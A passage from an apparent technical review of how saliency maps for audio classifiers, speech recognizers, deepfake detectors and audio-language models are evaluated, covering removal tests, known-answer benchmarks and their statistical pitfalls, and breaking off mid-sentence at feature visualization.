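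The researchers divided the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five bands of 1,600 Hz. They set one band of the spectrogram to zero at a time and recorded how much the anomaly score changed. They then averaged each saliency map within the same five bands and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. With five bands, swapping the two most important gives a correlation of 0.9, but swapping the most and least important gives −0.6.

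| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for a machine | Highest for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion was clearly the best method overall and did best on 9 of the 14 machines. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients had nearly equal averages, but Grad-CAM's results varied much more. On the toy train, Grad-CAM's ranking of the bands was, if anything, backwards. This would have been hard to spot from the saliency maps, because all four methods highlighted the low and middle frequencies, where these machines are usually loudest.

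Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors occlusion. The test blanks wide bands and occlusion blanks small patches, so the figure of 0.884 partly measures how well one kind of removal predicts another. The results for the other three methods are more informative because they don't blank anything.

The advantage would be smaller if the researchers had retrained the network after removing each band, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they did. The overview says they retrained it, while the description of how they measured the change in output mentions only blanking the input. For the correlations, they probably only blanked the input, since a saliency map describes one trained network and retraining would have produced five others.

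In a separate experiment, they did train and test the network leaving out one band at a time. They measured performance as the chance that a faulty recording gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one (50% for guessing). Without the lowest band, this fell from 73.5% to 63.0% on one group of machines and from 72.0% to 67.5% on the other. Without the highest band, it rose to 76.8% on the first group and fell to 69.0% on the second. This experiment shows which bands contain useful information, but it doesn't test the saliency maps.

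Bands this wide also limit what an auditor of a voice agent could learn from the test. The lowest band would contain a 100 Hz hum, the pitch of the voice and the first formant of every vowel, so a map could highlight the wrong one of the three and still get a perfect correlation.

### L-MAC: training a network to draw the map

The listenable maps of Paissan and colleagues, known as L-MAC, come from a second network, a decoder trained to pass removal tests. The classifier under study stays fixed. It recognizes 50 kinds of everyday sound, such as a crying baby or breaking glass, from a mel-spectrogram. The decoder uses the activations of the classifier's four deepest levels to produce a time-frequency mask. This mask applies to the ordinary spectrogram with evenly spaced frequencies, which software can turn back into sound.

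During training, software multiplies the spectrogram by the time-frequency mask, converts the result to mel bands and runs the classifier on it. It does the same with the part that the time-frequency mask removed. The decoder then adjusts its weights to reduce

$$-\lambda_{\text{in}}\log f(M\odot X)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{out}}\log f\big((1-M)\odot X\big)\;+\;\lambda_s\lVert M\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the classifier is confident about the kept part, and the second is small when it is unconfident about the removed part. The third term is proportional to the total size of the time-frequency mask and prevents the decoder from keeping everything. The λs weight the three terms. *f* refers to the class the classifier chose, even if that was wrong, because the aim is to explain the classifier's decision. L-MAC uses the phases of the original recording to produce sound. An optional second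 stage of training makes the result closer to the original sound but lowers the scores.

On recordings with background noise that the decoder had not seen in training, L-MAC's average increase was 36.25%, compared with 8.50% for Grad-CAM and at most 0.25% for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Its average drop was 1.15%, compared with 10.11% for Grad-CAM and more than 15% for the others. The scores for what remained after removal were much closer, at 0.20 for L-MAC and 0.17 for Grad-CAM. L-MAC also had the best input fidelity, but it was only 0.42, which means the classifier changed its answer for more than half of the recordings when it received L-MAC's explanation alone.

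This comparison favors L-MAC because its training loss is almost the same as the scores. The first term of the loss raises *f*(*M* ⊙ *X*), which is used to calculate average drop and average increase, and the second lowers the quantity that is subtracted in faithfulness on spectra. The gradient methods are not trained to improve these quantities. The good results on new recordings show that the decoder learned something general, but this need not be what the classifier used. A decoder that reads the classifier's activations could also learn to mask the spectrogram so that the remaining shapes raise the classifier's confidence, even if those shapes played no part in the original decision. The high average increase could occur whether the decoder found what the classifier used or produced shapes of this kind.

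Two further tests depend less on the training loss. In one, Paissan and colleagues removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell faster than after random removal, so the highlighted cells contained information about the classes. In the other, they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. An explanation of what the classifier has learned should change when that learning is gone. L-MAC's maps soon stopped resembling the originals, whereas Grad-CAM's barely changed.

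Grad-CAM had nevertheless scored best among the gradient methods. A map can evidently score fairly well on removal tests while depending very little on what the classifier learned, possibly because it marks the loud parts of a recording, which most classifiers need.

### Later comparisons

L-MAC's lead over Grad-CAM did not hold in every test. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) adapted L-MAC to CLAP, a model that compares recordings with text descriptions and can therefore classify sounds using any set of phrases. With removal on the ordinary spectrogram, the adapted method had an input fidelity of 0.90 on clean recordings, compared with 0.84 for Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. On recordings with background speech, Grad-CAM++ led by 0.72 to 0.62, though it highlighted areas several times larger, which helps on this score. However,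 its maps again hardly changed when the researchers randomized CLAP's weights, and for a recording of a cat, it drew the same map for "glass breaking" as for "cat".

One set of results in that study casts doubt on the score called faithfulness on spectra. When parts were removed from the ordinary spectrogram, every method scored 0.78 or 0.79 on clean recordings of the 50 everyday sounds. Even SmoothGrad did, although its time-frequency masks had an average value of 0.0001 and so removed almost nothing. Removing so little should hardly affect the classifier, and SmoothGrad scored only 0.02 when the removal was done on the mel-spectrogram. The uniform 0.78 probably reflects some effect of the processing unrelated to the maps.

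In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) compared a successor of L-MAC with three other methods on a classifier that detects disease in chickens from their calls. Different methods did best on different scores. CoughLIME, which perturbs regions of the spectrogram and fits a simple model to the results, had the highest average increase (49.9%) but by far the worst average drop (44.6%). AudioLIME, which switches separated sound sources on and off, had the best average drop (3.3%) but the lowest average increase (27.7%). Removing the highlighted part cut the classifier's confidence by 0.92 for AudioLIME, 0.91 for the L-MAC successor and 0.15 for CoughLIME. CoughLIME's results also varied greatly between recordings, so its averages are a poor guide to how it does on any one recording.

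Madabushi and colleagues object that removal scores can be high when a classifier relies on irrelevant background noise such as a ventilation fan. Their alternative checks whether several classifiers highlight the same moments, and it discounts steady sounds. This may suit a farmer who wants to find signs of disease. But an auditor needs to know whether a model relies on a fan or a hum, and if it does, a map that highlights that sound should get a high removal score.

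### Speech recognition and translation

A transcript can change in many ways, so removal tests need a different measure of change for speech recognizers. SPES, the patch-blanking method of Fucci and colleagues, measures the shift in the probabilities for the next token by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities the model gives each token *v* for the original and the altered spectrogram. Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and blanking a patch changes them to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A method that measures only the chosen word's probability would find no effect, because that probability is still 0.7. The KL divergence is 0.07, which shows that the patch helped the model tell the two less likely words apart.

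For each recording, SPES blanks about half of the patches at random and repeats this 20,000 times. There are 400, 500 or 600 patches per second of speech, depending on the patch size, but the total stops growing once a recording reaches 5 to 7.5 seconds. Varying the combinations helps when several patches carry the same evidence, because they are sometimes blanked together.

To test the maps, Fucci and colleagues removed the highest-ranked cells of each sentence in steps of 5% and computed the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken, capped at 100%. Averaged over all the steps, it was 92.5% for SPES, 71.4% for a method that blanks single cells at random and 65.0% for Bubble Noise, which covers the speech with noise except in a few elliptical windows. The average for SPES is so high because removing only a small share of the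 cells made most of the transcript wrong. For translation from English to German, they used BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score after removal was 2.3 for SPES, 8.8 for the random method and 10.9 for Bubble Noise.

Bubble Noise had only 1,000 runs per recording because it is slow, but SPES also did better when both had 1,000. Measuring only the probability of the chosen token reduced SPES's average word error rate from 92.5% to 87.4%, and replacing the patches of similar energy with a regular grid reduced it to 90.7%. What was measured therefore mattered more than the shape of the patches. But as with occlusion in the machine study, the deletion test sets cells to zero just as SPES does, while Bubble Noise adds noise. The difference between SPES and Bubble Noise might have been smaller if the test had covered speech with noise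 instead.

Newer work uses the recognizer's own attention. When a recognizer such as Whisper produces a token, each of its many attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions in the audio. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, combine these heads in a method called LEAF-X, which trusts focused heads more than diffuse ones. They measure focus by the entropy *H* of a head's weights over *T* positions and give the head a weight of

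$$w=\left(1-\frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where τ is a setting. With τ = 1 and 1,500 positions, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 15 of them gets a weight of 0.63, and one that spreads it over all of them gets 0. LEAF-X also favors attention to which the token's probability is sensitive, and it follows the attention through the layers. An optional last step switches off each layer's access to the audio in turn and gives more weight to the layers whose loss hurts the prediction most.

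On Whisper, LEAF-X had the best deletion score, 0.45 (lower is better). The best competing attention method scored 0.51, blanking stretches of time scored 0.60, and integrated gradients scored 0.65. Ranjan and colleagues rescaled all the scores to between 0 and 1, so they only show how the methods compare with each other. They also estimate that deletion scores vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, which is about the size of LEAF-X's lead over the best competitor. They call their metrics proxies and recommend the method as support for an audit, not as a guarantee.

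This ranking differs from the one in the machine study, where blanking came first, so a ranking from one kind of model or test may not hold for another. LEAF-X also assigns importance only to moments in time. For the caller with a hum on the line, it could show which half-second mattered for a word but not whether the vowel or the hum was responsible.

### Models that take the waveform

Some models take the raw waveform as input, and their saliency maps score each of its 16,000 samples per second. These maps are almost unreadable because a single sample has no pitch and can't be recognized as part of a speech sound. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) convert these scores into scores for frequencies without retraining the model.

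They start from the fact that every sample is a sum of contributions from all the frequencies. One can therefore imagine an extra layer in front of the model that rebuilds the waveform from its frequencies. The layer leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and layer-wise relevance propagation can pass scores back through it. If *c*<sub>k,n</sub> is the contribution of frequency *k* to sample *x*<sub>n</sub>, and *R*<sub>n</sub> is the relevance of that sample, then the relevance of the frequency is

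$$R_k=\sum_{n}\frac{c_{k,n}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

For example, suppose a sample has the value 0.5, with 0.4 from a 200 Hz component and 0.1 from a hum. If the sample's relevance is 10, the component receives 8 and the hum 2, so the total stays the same. For a spectrogram, the same calculation runs separately in each time window. When large contributions nearly cancel, the sample's value *x*<sub>n</sub>, which is the denominator, is close to zero, and the shares become very large numbers of opposite sign. Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the calculation stable.

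They applied this to a network that classified speakers as male or female from the waveform. The sample-by-sample map spread evenly over the loud parts of the recording and revealed no strategy. For a female speaker, the converted map highlighted a pitch of 180 to 200 Hz and its harmonics. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) uses the same conversion for classifiers of everyday sounds. FreqRISE, an alternative that needs no access to the network's internals, blanks random parts of the spectrogram. It takes many runs and its maps are often noisy, according to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026).

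The conversion allows removal tests on the same model with different units, which Vielhaben and colleagues ran on a network that recognizes spoken digits. For integrated gradients, the area under the insertion curve was 0.34 when they added single samples and 0.67 when they added spectrogram cells, so the choice of unit would strongly affect how a reader judges the method. But they caution against comparing the units directly, because setting a sample to zero creates different artifacts from setting a cell to zero.

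### Sounds the model never met

Every removal test calls for caution because a model learns from complete recordings and may behave erratically on one with holes in it. Its confidence may fall because the removed part mattered or because the altered sound was strange. Removal can also add misleading evidence. Blanking a twentieth of a second in the middle of a vowel creates a sudden silence followed by a sudden onset, much like a /p/ or /t/.

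One response is to fill the gap with noise, as Bubble Noise does. This avoids silent gaps, and many models were trained on audio that contains noise. It also resembles real calls, where a passing truck can cover a word. But the added noise can sound like rain or a running tap, and a classifier may have classes for those sounds.

Another response is to fill the gaps with the average energy, as SPES does. Fucci and colleagues point out that a common training technique, SpecAugment, fills gaps with the same value, so their recognizer was trained on gaps filled this way. This answers only part of the objection, because the pattern of gaps still differs from training. SpecAugment blanks whole stretches of time and whole frequency bands, whereas SPES blanks half of several hundred irregular patches per second.

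*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a third kind of filling. It studies autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce normal machine sounds, so that poor reproduction suggests a fault. The test replaces the highlighted cells with the network's own reconstruction, which resembles normal sound, and measures how much the total reconstruction error falls. A map of the reconstruction error itself scored best, which is nearly inevitable because replacing the cells with the largest errors removes the most error.

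The most thorough response is Remove and Retrain, which deletes the highlighted cells from all the recordings and trains a new model on the result, so that the model has seen such holes in training. Madabushi and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and list two corrections, F-Fidelity and Remove and Debias, that need less because they avoid retraining. Remove and Debias also addresses a less obvious problem: the outline of the removed region can reveal the class, as when a hole in the shape of a siren's rising and falling tone still identifies the siren.

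Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new model can learn from evidence that the original did not use. Suppose a deepfake detector relies entirely on a faint buzz, but the synthetic voices also have unnatural pauses. A detector retrained without the buzz may still be accurate because it uses the pauses instead. The test would then wrongly suggest that the buzz was unimportant to the original detector.

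A simpler safeguard is to remove random regions of the same size and similar shape, fill them the same way, and compare the effect with that of removing the highlighted regions. Any damage caused only by the gaps themselves should appear in both cases. Removing a loud region changes the sound more than removing a quiet one, so the random regions should also match the highlighted ones in energy.

An auditor usually cannot retrain a voice agent, but can often test a saliency map without removing parts of the sound. If the map highlights a hum on the line, the auditor can add a similar hum to clear calls and check whether the agent's answers become vaguer. Calls with a hum are ordinary, so a change in the answers would be hard to attribute to an unfamiliar kind of sound.

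## Testing saliency maps where the right answer is known

A removal test damages the recording, and the damage can affect the model as much as the loss of evidence does. Researchers can instead test a saliency map on recordings where they already know which part should decide the answer, for example because they spliced a synthetic word into a genuine sentence or added a cough at a chosen moment. The map scores well if it highlights that part. However, the model may have reached the right decision from something else. If a deepfake detector reacts to a click where the synthetic word joins the genuine speech, a faithful map will highlight the click and get a poor score.

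### Annotated events and planted coughs

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) tested saliency maps on recordings with known event times. One model detected the word "little" in read speech, another detected speech, music and dogs in AudioSet clips, and a third counted the kicks in random sequences of ten drum sounds. To make the maps, the researchers blanked random stretches of each recording and fitted a simpler model that predicts the output from the pattern of gaps. They measured how often a tenth-of-a-second slice inside the event ranked above a slice outside it, and guessing would score 0.5. For "little", every method they compared scored nearly 1.

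This test assumes that the model uses nothing outside the annotated event and that every part of the event matters. The second assumption is wrong for drums, because most of a drum's energy comes at the start of the hit. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's score rose to nearly 1 and the methods' ranking did not change. The first assumption is harder to check. The researchers tested only recordings that the model had classified correctly, but a model could still recognize a dog partly from its owner's voice. Their removal score also conflicted with the annotations. For drums, a Shapley-based method ranked first by the removal score but last by the annotations.

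Researchers can plant a sound in the training data and then check that the model uses it. Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech and trained a classifier on the result. Its score for recognizing happiness rose from 0.76 to 0.94, where guessing again scores 0.5, so it had evidently learned to use the coughs. The best explanation method located the coughs with a score of 0.92.

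A model does not necessarily use a correlation in its training data, as Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) showed in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained classifiers on clips in which one class always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter or dogs with a clock, and then tested them on clips without the second sound. The score for liquid sounds fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without female speech. The score for dogs hardly changed without the clock, so a saliency map that did not highlight the clock would be correct.

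Four of the five classifiers had learned such a shortcut. To find the shortcuts from the explanations, the researchers extracted the highlighted moments, had six audio-language models describe them, and used a language model to collect the recurring descriptions. This method identified the second sound in three of the four cases, but for birds with wind it produced only "continuous sound".

### Four maps of one deepfake detector

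In most deepfakes, nobody knows which moments reveal that the recording is fake, so researchers have often judged saliency maps by looking and listening. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, instead compared four methods on whole datasets. Their detector combines the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 with a classifier called AASIST. Its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech) was 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019, a fairly clean dataset similar to its training data, and 10.8% on In-the-Wild, which has more realistic recordings and newer fakes.

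One method was Grad-CAM. Two others, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, approximate Shapley values, DeepSHAP by comparing each recording with 20 genuine ones and GradientSHAP by comparing it with silence. The fourth was the researchers' own method, Gradient Average Transformer Relevancy (GATR), which follows the encoder's attention from layer to layer. It starts with a table *R* in which each position in the audio is relevant only to itself, and updates the table at each layer *i*:

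$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A_i R, \qquad \bar A_i = \text{average over heads of } (\nabla A_i \odot A_i)^+$$

Here *A*<sub>i</sub> holds the attention weights and ∇*A*<sub>i</sub> the effect of a small change in each weight on the detector's score. Multiplying them cell by cell and dropping negative values leaves the attention that supports the class in question. After the last layer, row *t* of *R* contains the relevance of every position in the audio to position *t*. GATR subtracts the starting values, which would otherwise dominate, and averages the rows:

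$$r = \frac{\sum_t W_t R_t}{\sum_t W_t}$$

The weight *W*<sub>t</sub> is larger for positions whose attention in the last layer has more effect on the score. Finally, GATR stretches *r* to the length of the recording.

To compare maps across thousands of recordings, Grinberg and colleagues sorted all moments into categories, such as speech and non-speech, and calculated each category's relative contribution:

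$$\mathrm{RCQ}_c = 100\cdot\frac{S_c - S_{\text{all}}}{S_{\text{all}}}$$

*S*<sub>c</sub> is the average saliency score in category *c*, and *S*<sub>all</sub> is the average over all moments. If the average is 0.25 for speech and 0.20 for the whole dataset, the relative contribution of speech is +25.

For the same detector, DeepSHAP attributed decisions mainly to non-speech, while GradientSHAP highlighted speech. The choice of baseline may explain part of this difference. GradientSHAP multiplies each gradient by the difference between the recording and the baseline, so a nearly silent moment gets a score near zero when the baseline is silence, even if the detector relies on that moment.

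### Partly faked recordings

To find out which map to believe, Grinberg and colleagues used PartialSpoof, a dataset of recordings that contain genuine and synthetic stretches with known boundaries. If the detector classifies such a recording as fake, a good map should give the synthetic stretches higher scores. Besides the relative contribution, they calculated the relevance mass, which is the share of the total score that falls in the synthetic stretches, and the relevance rank, which is the share of the highest-scoring moments that fall there. The table also gives the result of a removal test on ASVspoof 2019, which replaced the highest-scoring moments with noise. A higher figure in this test means the detector made more errors.

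| Method | Removal test | Contribution of genuine parts | Contribution of faked parts | Relevance mass | Relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | −0.70 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 | −0.70 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 14.6 | −0.70 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

GradientSHAP had the best result on this removal test but scored the genuine parts above the faked ones. It likely did well on the test partly because it highlights speech in general, and replacing speech with noise would confuse almost any detector. When the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring moments, which should do little harm, GATR was clearly the best. They chose GATR for further analysis because it did best on most measures.

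The contributions in the table look more decisive than they are. Grinberg and colleagues divided each method's values by the largest one, so 1.00 shows only that the faked parts scored higher, not by how much. The figure of 0.70 also has nothing to do with the quality of the maps. If a fraction *p* of the time is faked, the two contributions must balance:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{faked}} + (1-p)\cdot\mathrm{RCQ}_{\text{genuine}} = 0$$

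With values of 1.00 and −0.70, *p* is 0.70 / 1.70, or about 0.41. A map that gave every moment the same score would therefore have a relevance mass of roughly 0.41, and a random map would have about the same relevance rank. Grad-CAM is barely better than chance and DeepSHAP only slightly better. GATR's rank of 0.51 is a real improvement, but about half of its highest-scoring moments are still in genuine speech.

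Some of those moments may still be ones that the detector uses. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, includes a Grad-CAM analysis of a different detector on PartialSpoof. The joins between genuine and synthetic stretches had the highest relative contribution, in line with an earlier study. A join is good evidence of tampering, but a test that counts only the synthetic stretches as correct would penalize a map for highlighting the genuine side of the join.

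The fake part of a recording may also overlap in time with a genuine one, as when synthetic speech plays over real street noise. A map over time, such as GATR's, cannot show which of the two sounds the detector reacted to. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) tested detectors on mixtures of speech and other sounds and found that every detector caught fake sound events more accurately than fake speech, although most of the gap came from poor performance on one unfamiliar type of data.

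### Findings that did not carry over

Grinberg and colleagues then used GATR to check some common beliefs about deepfake detectors. In an earlier study, researchers had looked at maps and listened to 100 random recordings per attack type, and concluded that the telltale artifacts may lie in vowels. On fake recordings from ASVspoof 2019, unstressed vowels had the highest relative contribution, with consonants second among the speech sounds. On the In-the-Wild dataset, all vowels contributed about equally and consonants contributed least.

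In fake recordings, low-energy speech, which the researchers used to identify the beginnings and ends of voiced stretches, mattered most on ASVspoof 2019 and least on In-the-Wild, where the loudest speech mattered most. In genuine recordings from both datasets, non-speech contributed most, and low-energy speech mattered more than louder speech. If the detector does rely so much on non-speech, background noise or a noise-removal filter could easily disturb it.

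The detector may use different evidence in the two datasets, since the fakes come from different systems. But the maps may also be less reliable on In-the-Wild. The researchers always computed the map for the correct class, and the detector was wrong more often on that dataset, so more of its maps explain a decision the detector didn't make. In either case, a claim such as "this detector listens to vowels" needs to specify the dataset.

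### Genuine recordings passed through a vocoder

PartialSpoof labels stretches of time but not frequencies. To get labels for individual spectrogram cells, researchers can convert a genuine recording to a mel-spectrogram and have a vocoder turn it back into sound. The result has the same speaker, words and timing as the original, so any difference between the two must come from the vocoder. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, used such pairs to create reference maps. Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GRIDEX*, give the calculation as

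$$D(t,f)=\frac{\big|G(M_s)(t,f)-G(M_b)(t,f)\big|}{G(M_b)(t,f)+\epsilon}$$

where *M*<sub>s</sub> and *M*<sub>b</sub> are the magnitude spectrograms of the vocoded and the genuine recording, *G* is a slight blur that suppresses isolated specks, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The 5% of cells with the largest values count as artifacts.

Because *D* measures relative change, a quiet cell that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 gets a value of 2, while a loud one that goes from 1.0 to 1.5 gets 0.5. The reference map can therefore mark differences that nobody would hear. Do and colleagues note that the size of a difference doesn't establish whether people can hear it.

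Grinberg and colleagues compared these references with maps from DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. On an overlap scale from 0 to 100, the three methods scored between 4 and 8, while two random selections of 5% of the cells would score about 5. The maps also looked alike for two fakes made from the same recording by different vocoders, although the artifacts were in different places. The researchers suspect the methods were highlighting the content of the speech.

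They then trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, to draw the reference maps. One received the detector's internal activations and scored 46 and 50 on the two datasets. The other received only the spectrogram and scored 55 and 49. The second model had no information about the detector, so a high score on this test shows only that a method can find vocoder artifacts. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because the detector may not use those artifacts.

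Pairs also allow a gentler removal test, because the genuine recording can fill the gaps. Grinberg and colleagues kept the highlighted cells of the fake recording and replaced the rest with the matching cells from the genuine one. If the highlighted cells had contained all the evidence, the detector's confidence that the recording was fake would have stayed high. With the diffusion model that used the detector's activations, confidence dropped by 68% on one dataset, compared with 91% to 96% for the older methods. On the other dataset it dropped by 85%, slightly more than GradientSHAP's 81%. So most of the evidence the detector used was probably outside the highlighted cells, or depended on a combination of cells inside and outside them.

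GRIDEX, by Do and colleagues, uses the reference maps to train a vision-language model (one that takes images and text) to explain suspicious recordings in words. Given a spectrogram divided into 16 large cells, the model picks the three that look most suspicious and describes each one. It found 39% of the correct cells, compared with 24% for the best general-purpose model and 19% for random choice. It often chose the same few cells, which suggests it had partly learned where artifacts usually are. GRIDEX only explains recordings that a detector has already flagged and uses no information from inside the detector, so its explanation may point to a real artifact that had no part in the detector's decision.

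The pairs exist only for speech that a vocoder has copied from a recording. A text-to-speech system starts from written words, so there is no original recording to subtract. Even if the same person reads the same sentence, the pauses, pitch and speed will differ. A vowel that begins a tenth of a second later produces large differences at both its old and new positions, which would hide the artifacts. Voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, can also change timing and intonation. Good results on vocoded speech therefore don't show how well a method explains decisions about fully synthetic voices.

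### Sorting scores by speech sound

A saliency map that highlights cells of a spectrogram is hard to read even when it is correct. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing the map at the boundaries between phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. A reviewer can then see that a particular "s" or "o" mattered.

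Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, applied a similar idea to the 680,774 recordings of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. Their detector had an equal error rate of 8.5%. They used Grad-CAM to make one map of the evidence for "genuine" and another for "fake". They then transcribed each recording with Whisper and used alignment software to find when each phoneme began and ended. They scored each phoneme by averaging the map over its duration.

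They had scores for enough phonemes to test for patterns statistically. The importance of every phoneme they examined depended on which system had made the fake. The effect was largest for the vowel in "go", where the choice of system accounted for 13.5% of the variation in scores. The "genuine" maps mostly peaked near the boundaries between phonemes, while the "fake" maps peaked further inside the phonemes. Pauses and other non-speech received 25% of the "genuine" score for one synthesis system and 7% for another, although the detector caught fakes from both about equally well. The most important phonemes also differed between speakers, and the detector's confidence differed by gender for 15 of the 16 types of fake.

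These patterns would be hard to find by looking at individual spectrograms, but averaging also hides information. Suppose a vowel lasts 100 milliseconds and the detector reacts only to a 10-millisecond click within it. If the click scores 1 and the rest 0, the vowel's average is 0.1, and a neighboring sound with a steady score of 0.2 will look twice as important. Like LEAF-X, the method gives no information about frequency. Transcription errors add to the problem, especially in degraded or strongly synthetic speech.

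A high score at a vowel's position also doesn't prove that the sound of the vowel caused it, because each vector from the detector's speech encoder, WavLM, can include information from the whole recording. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM doesn't establish causes, and leave tests that remove individual phonemes to future work.

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, did carry out such a check. They used integrated gradients to find the most important moments for three detectors that all use WavLM, and labeled those moments by hand. One detector relied mainly on non-speech and background, another on artifacts in particular phonemes, and the third on word boundaries and the integrity of the spectrum. Masking each detector's main cue lowered its performance. The detectors perform similarly but rely on different cues, so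 a fake recording has no single correct map, even when all three classify it correctly.

### Questions about a known sound

Audio-language models raise a more basic question, which is whether they use the audio at all. On some music quizzes, replacing the recording with noise hardly changes their accuracy. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, measured how much the audio contributes to an answer. They silenced short stretches of the recording and masked words of the question in many combinations, and calculated a Shapley value φ for each stretch and each word. The share of the audio is

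$$\text{audio share}=\frac{\sum_{\text{audio}}|\varphi|}{\sum_{\text{audio}}|\varphi|+\sum_{\text{text}}|\varphi|}$$

Qwen-Audio had a share of 0.23 and scored 44% on a multiple-choice test. MU-LLaMA had a larger share, 0.50, but scored only 30%, so a larger share doesn't mean that a model uses the audio better. Because the formula ignores signs, it also counts sounds that pushed the model away from its answer. In a few questions about a single sound, such as a bell, Qwen-Audio's positive values often coincided with that sound. Morais and Fuentes had to mark these sounds by hand and found only 13 suitable questions.

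In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check possible on a large scale by building their own recordings. They placed about three sounds, such as a dog bark and a door slam, in each of 1,000 ten-second scenes. They generated yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs, how often it occurs and the order of sounds. The benchmark has 7,000 questions, including those about altered versions of the scenes. The software records when each sound starts and stops, so the researchers know which moments a question is about.

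They divide each scene into 20 windows of half a second, silence them in different combinations and measure the effect on how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no". If *e*<sub>t</sub> is the size of the Shapley value in window *t*, *G* the set of windows containing the sound in question, |*G*| their number and *T* the total number of windows, then

$$\text{attribution mass } A=\frac{\sum_{t\in G}e_t}{\sum_{t}e_t},\qquad \text{density ratio } D=A\cdot\frac{T}{|G|}$$

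If a bark lasts 2 of the 10 seconds and receives 30% of the attribution, its mass is 0.3 and its density ratio is 1.5. The researchers call an answer grounded if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the sound's share of the attribution is larger than its share of the time. They also calculate versions that count only positive or only negative values.

The five models that Morais and colleagues tested had accuracies between 55% and 78% on the unaltered scenes, but their average attribution mass was nearly the same, from 0.26 to 0.31. Between 67% and 73% of the wrong answers were grounded. The researchers conclude that when the models answer wrongly, they have usually located the relevant sound but failed to interpret it.

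That conclusion may be too strong. Between 69% and 73% of all answers were grounded, so being grounded hardly distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The threshold is also low. Much of each scene is background noise, and silencing any distinct sound probably affects a model more than silencing the background. A sound can therefore exceed the scene's average even if the model has not linked it to the question. Comparing the sound with others in the same scene would be a stricter test. In scenes with overlapping sounds, the other sounds together received more attribution than the one in question, for every model.

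Morais and colleagues also report that in 24% to 39% of cases the attribution was on the right sound but favored the wrong answer. The paper's main text defines a positive value as support for the answer the model gave, but its appendix defines it as support for "yes". Each Shapley estimate comes from about five random orderings of the windows, so the researchers draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions.

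The altered scenes provide evidence that does not depend on Shapley values. When a change, such as a different background, left the correct answer the same, the models changed their answers in 9% to 20% of cases. When a change reversed the correct answer, for example by removing the sound or swapping the order of two sounds, the models usually kept the same answer. Qwen3-Omni, the most responsive model, changed its answer in 46% of these cases, and Audio Flamingo Next, the least responsive, in 23%.

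## Feature visualization in sound, and sounds a model cannot tell apart

A saliency map doesn't show an auditor what a unit inside the model responds to in general, such as whether a unit in a voice agent responds to the caller's accent. To find out, researchers synthesize or collect sounds that activate the unit strongly and listen for what they have in common. This works only if sounds that produce similar activations in the network also sound alike to people. In the late stages of two networks trained to recognize words, such sounds often did not sound alike to people.

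### Synthesizing a sound for one unit

The usual method of synthesis, the gradient procedure known as activation maximization, needs a constraint to produce anything a person can interpret. This is often a penalty *R*, called a regularizer, that is large for unnatural inputs. With *a* for the unit's activation, the goal is then

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\big(a(x)-R(x)\big)$$

and the software approaches it in steps:

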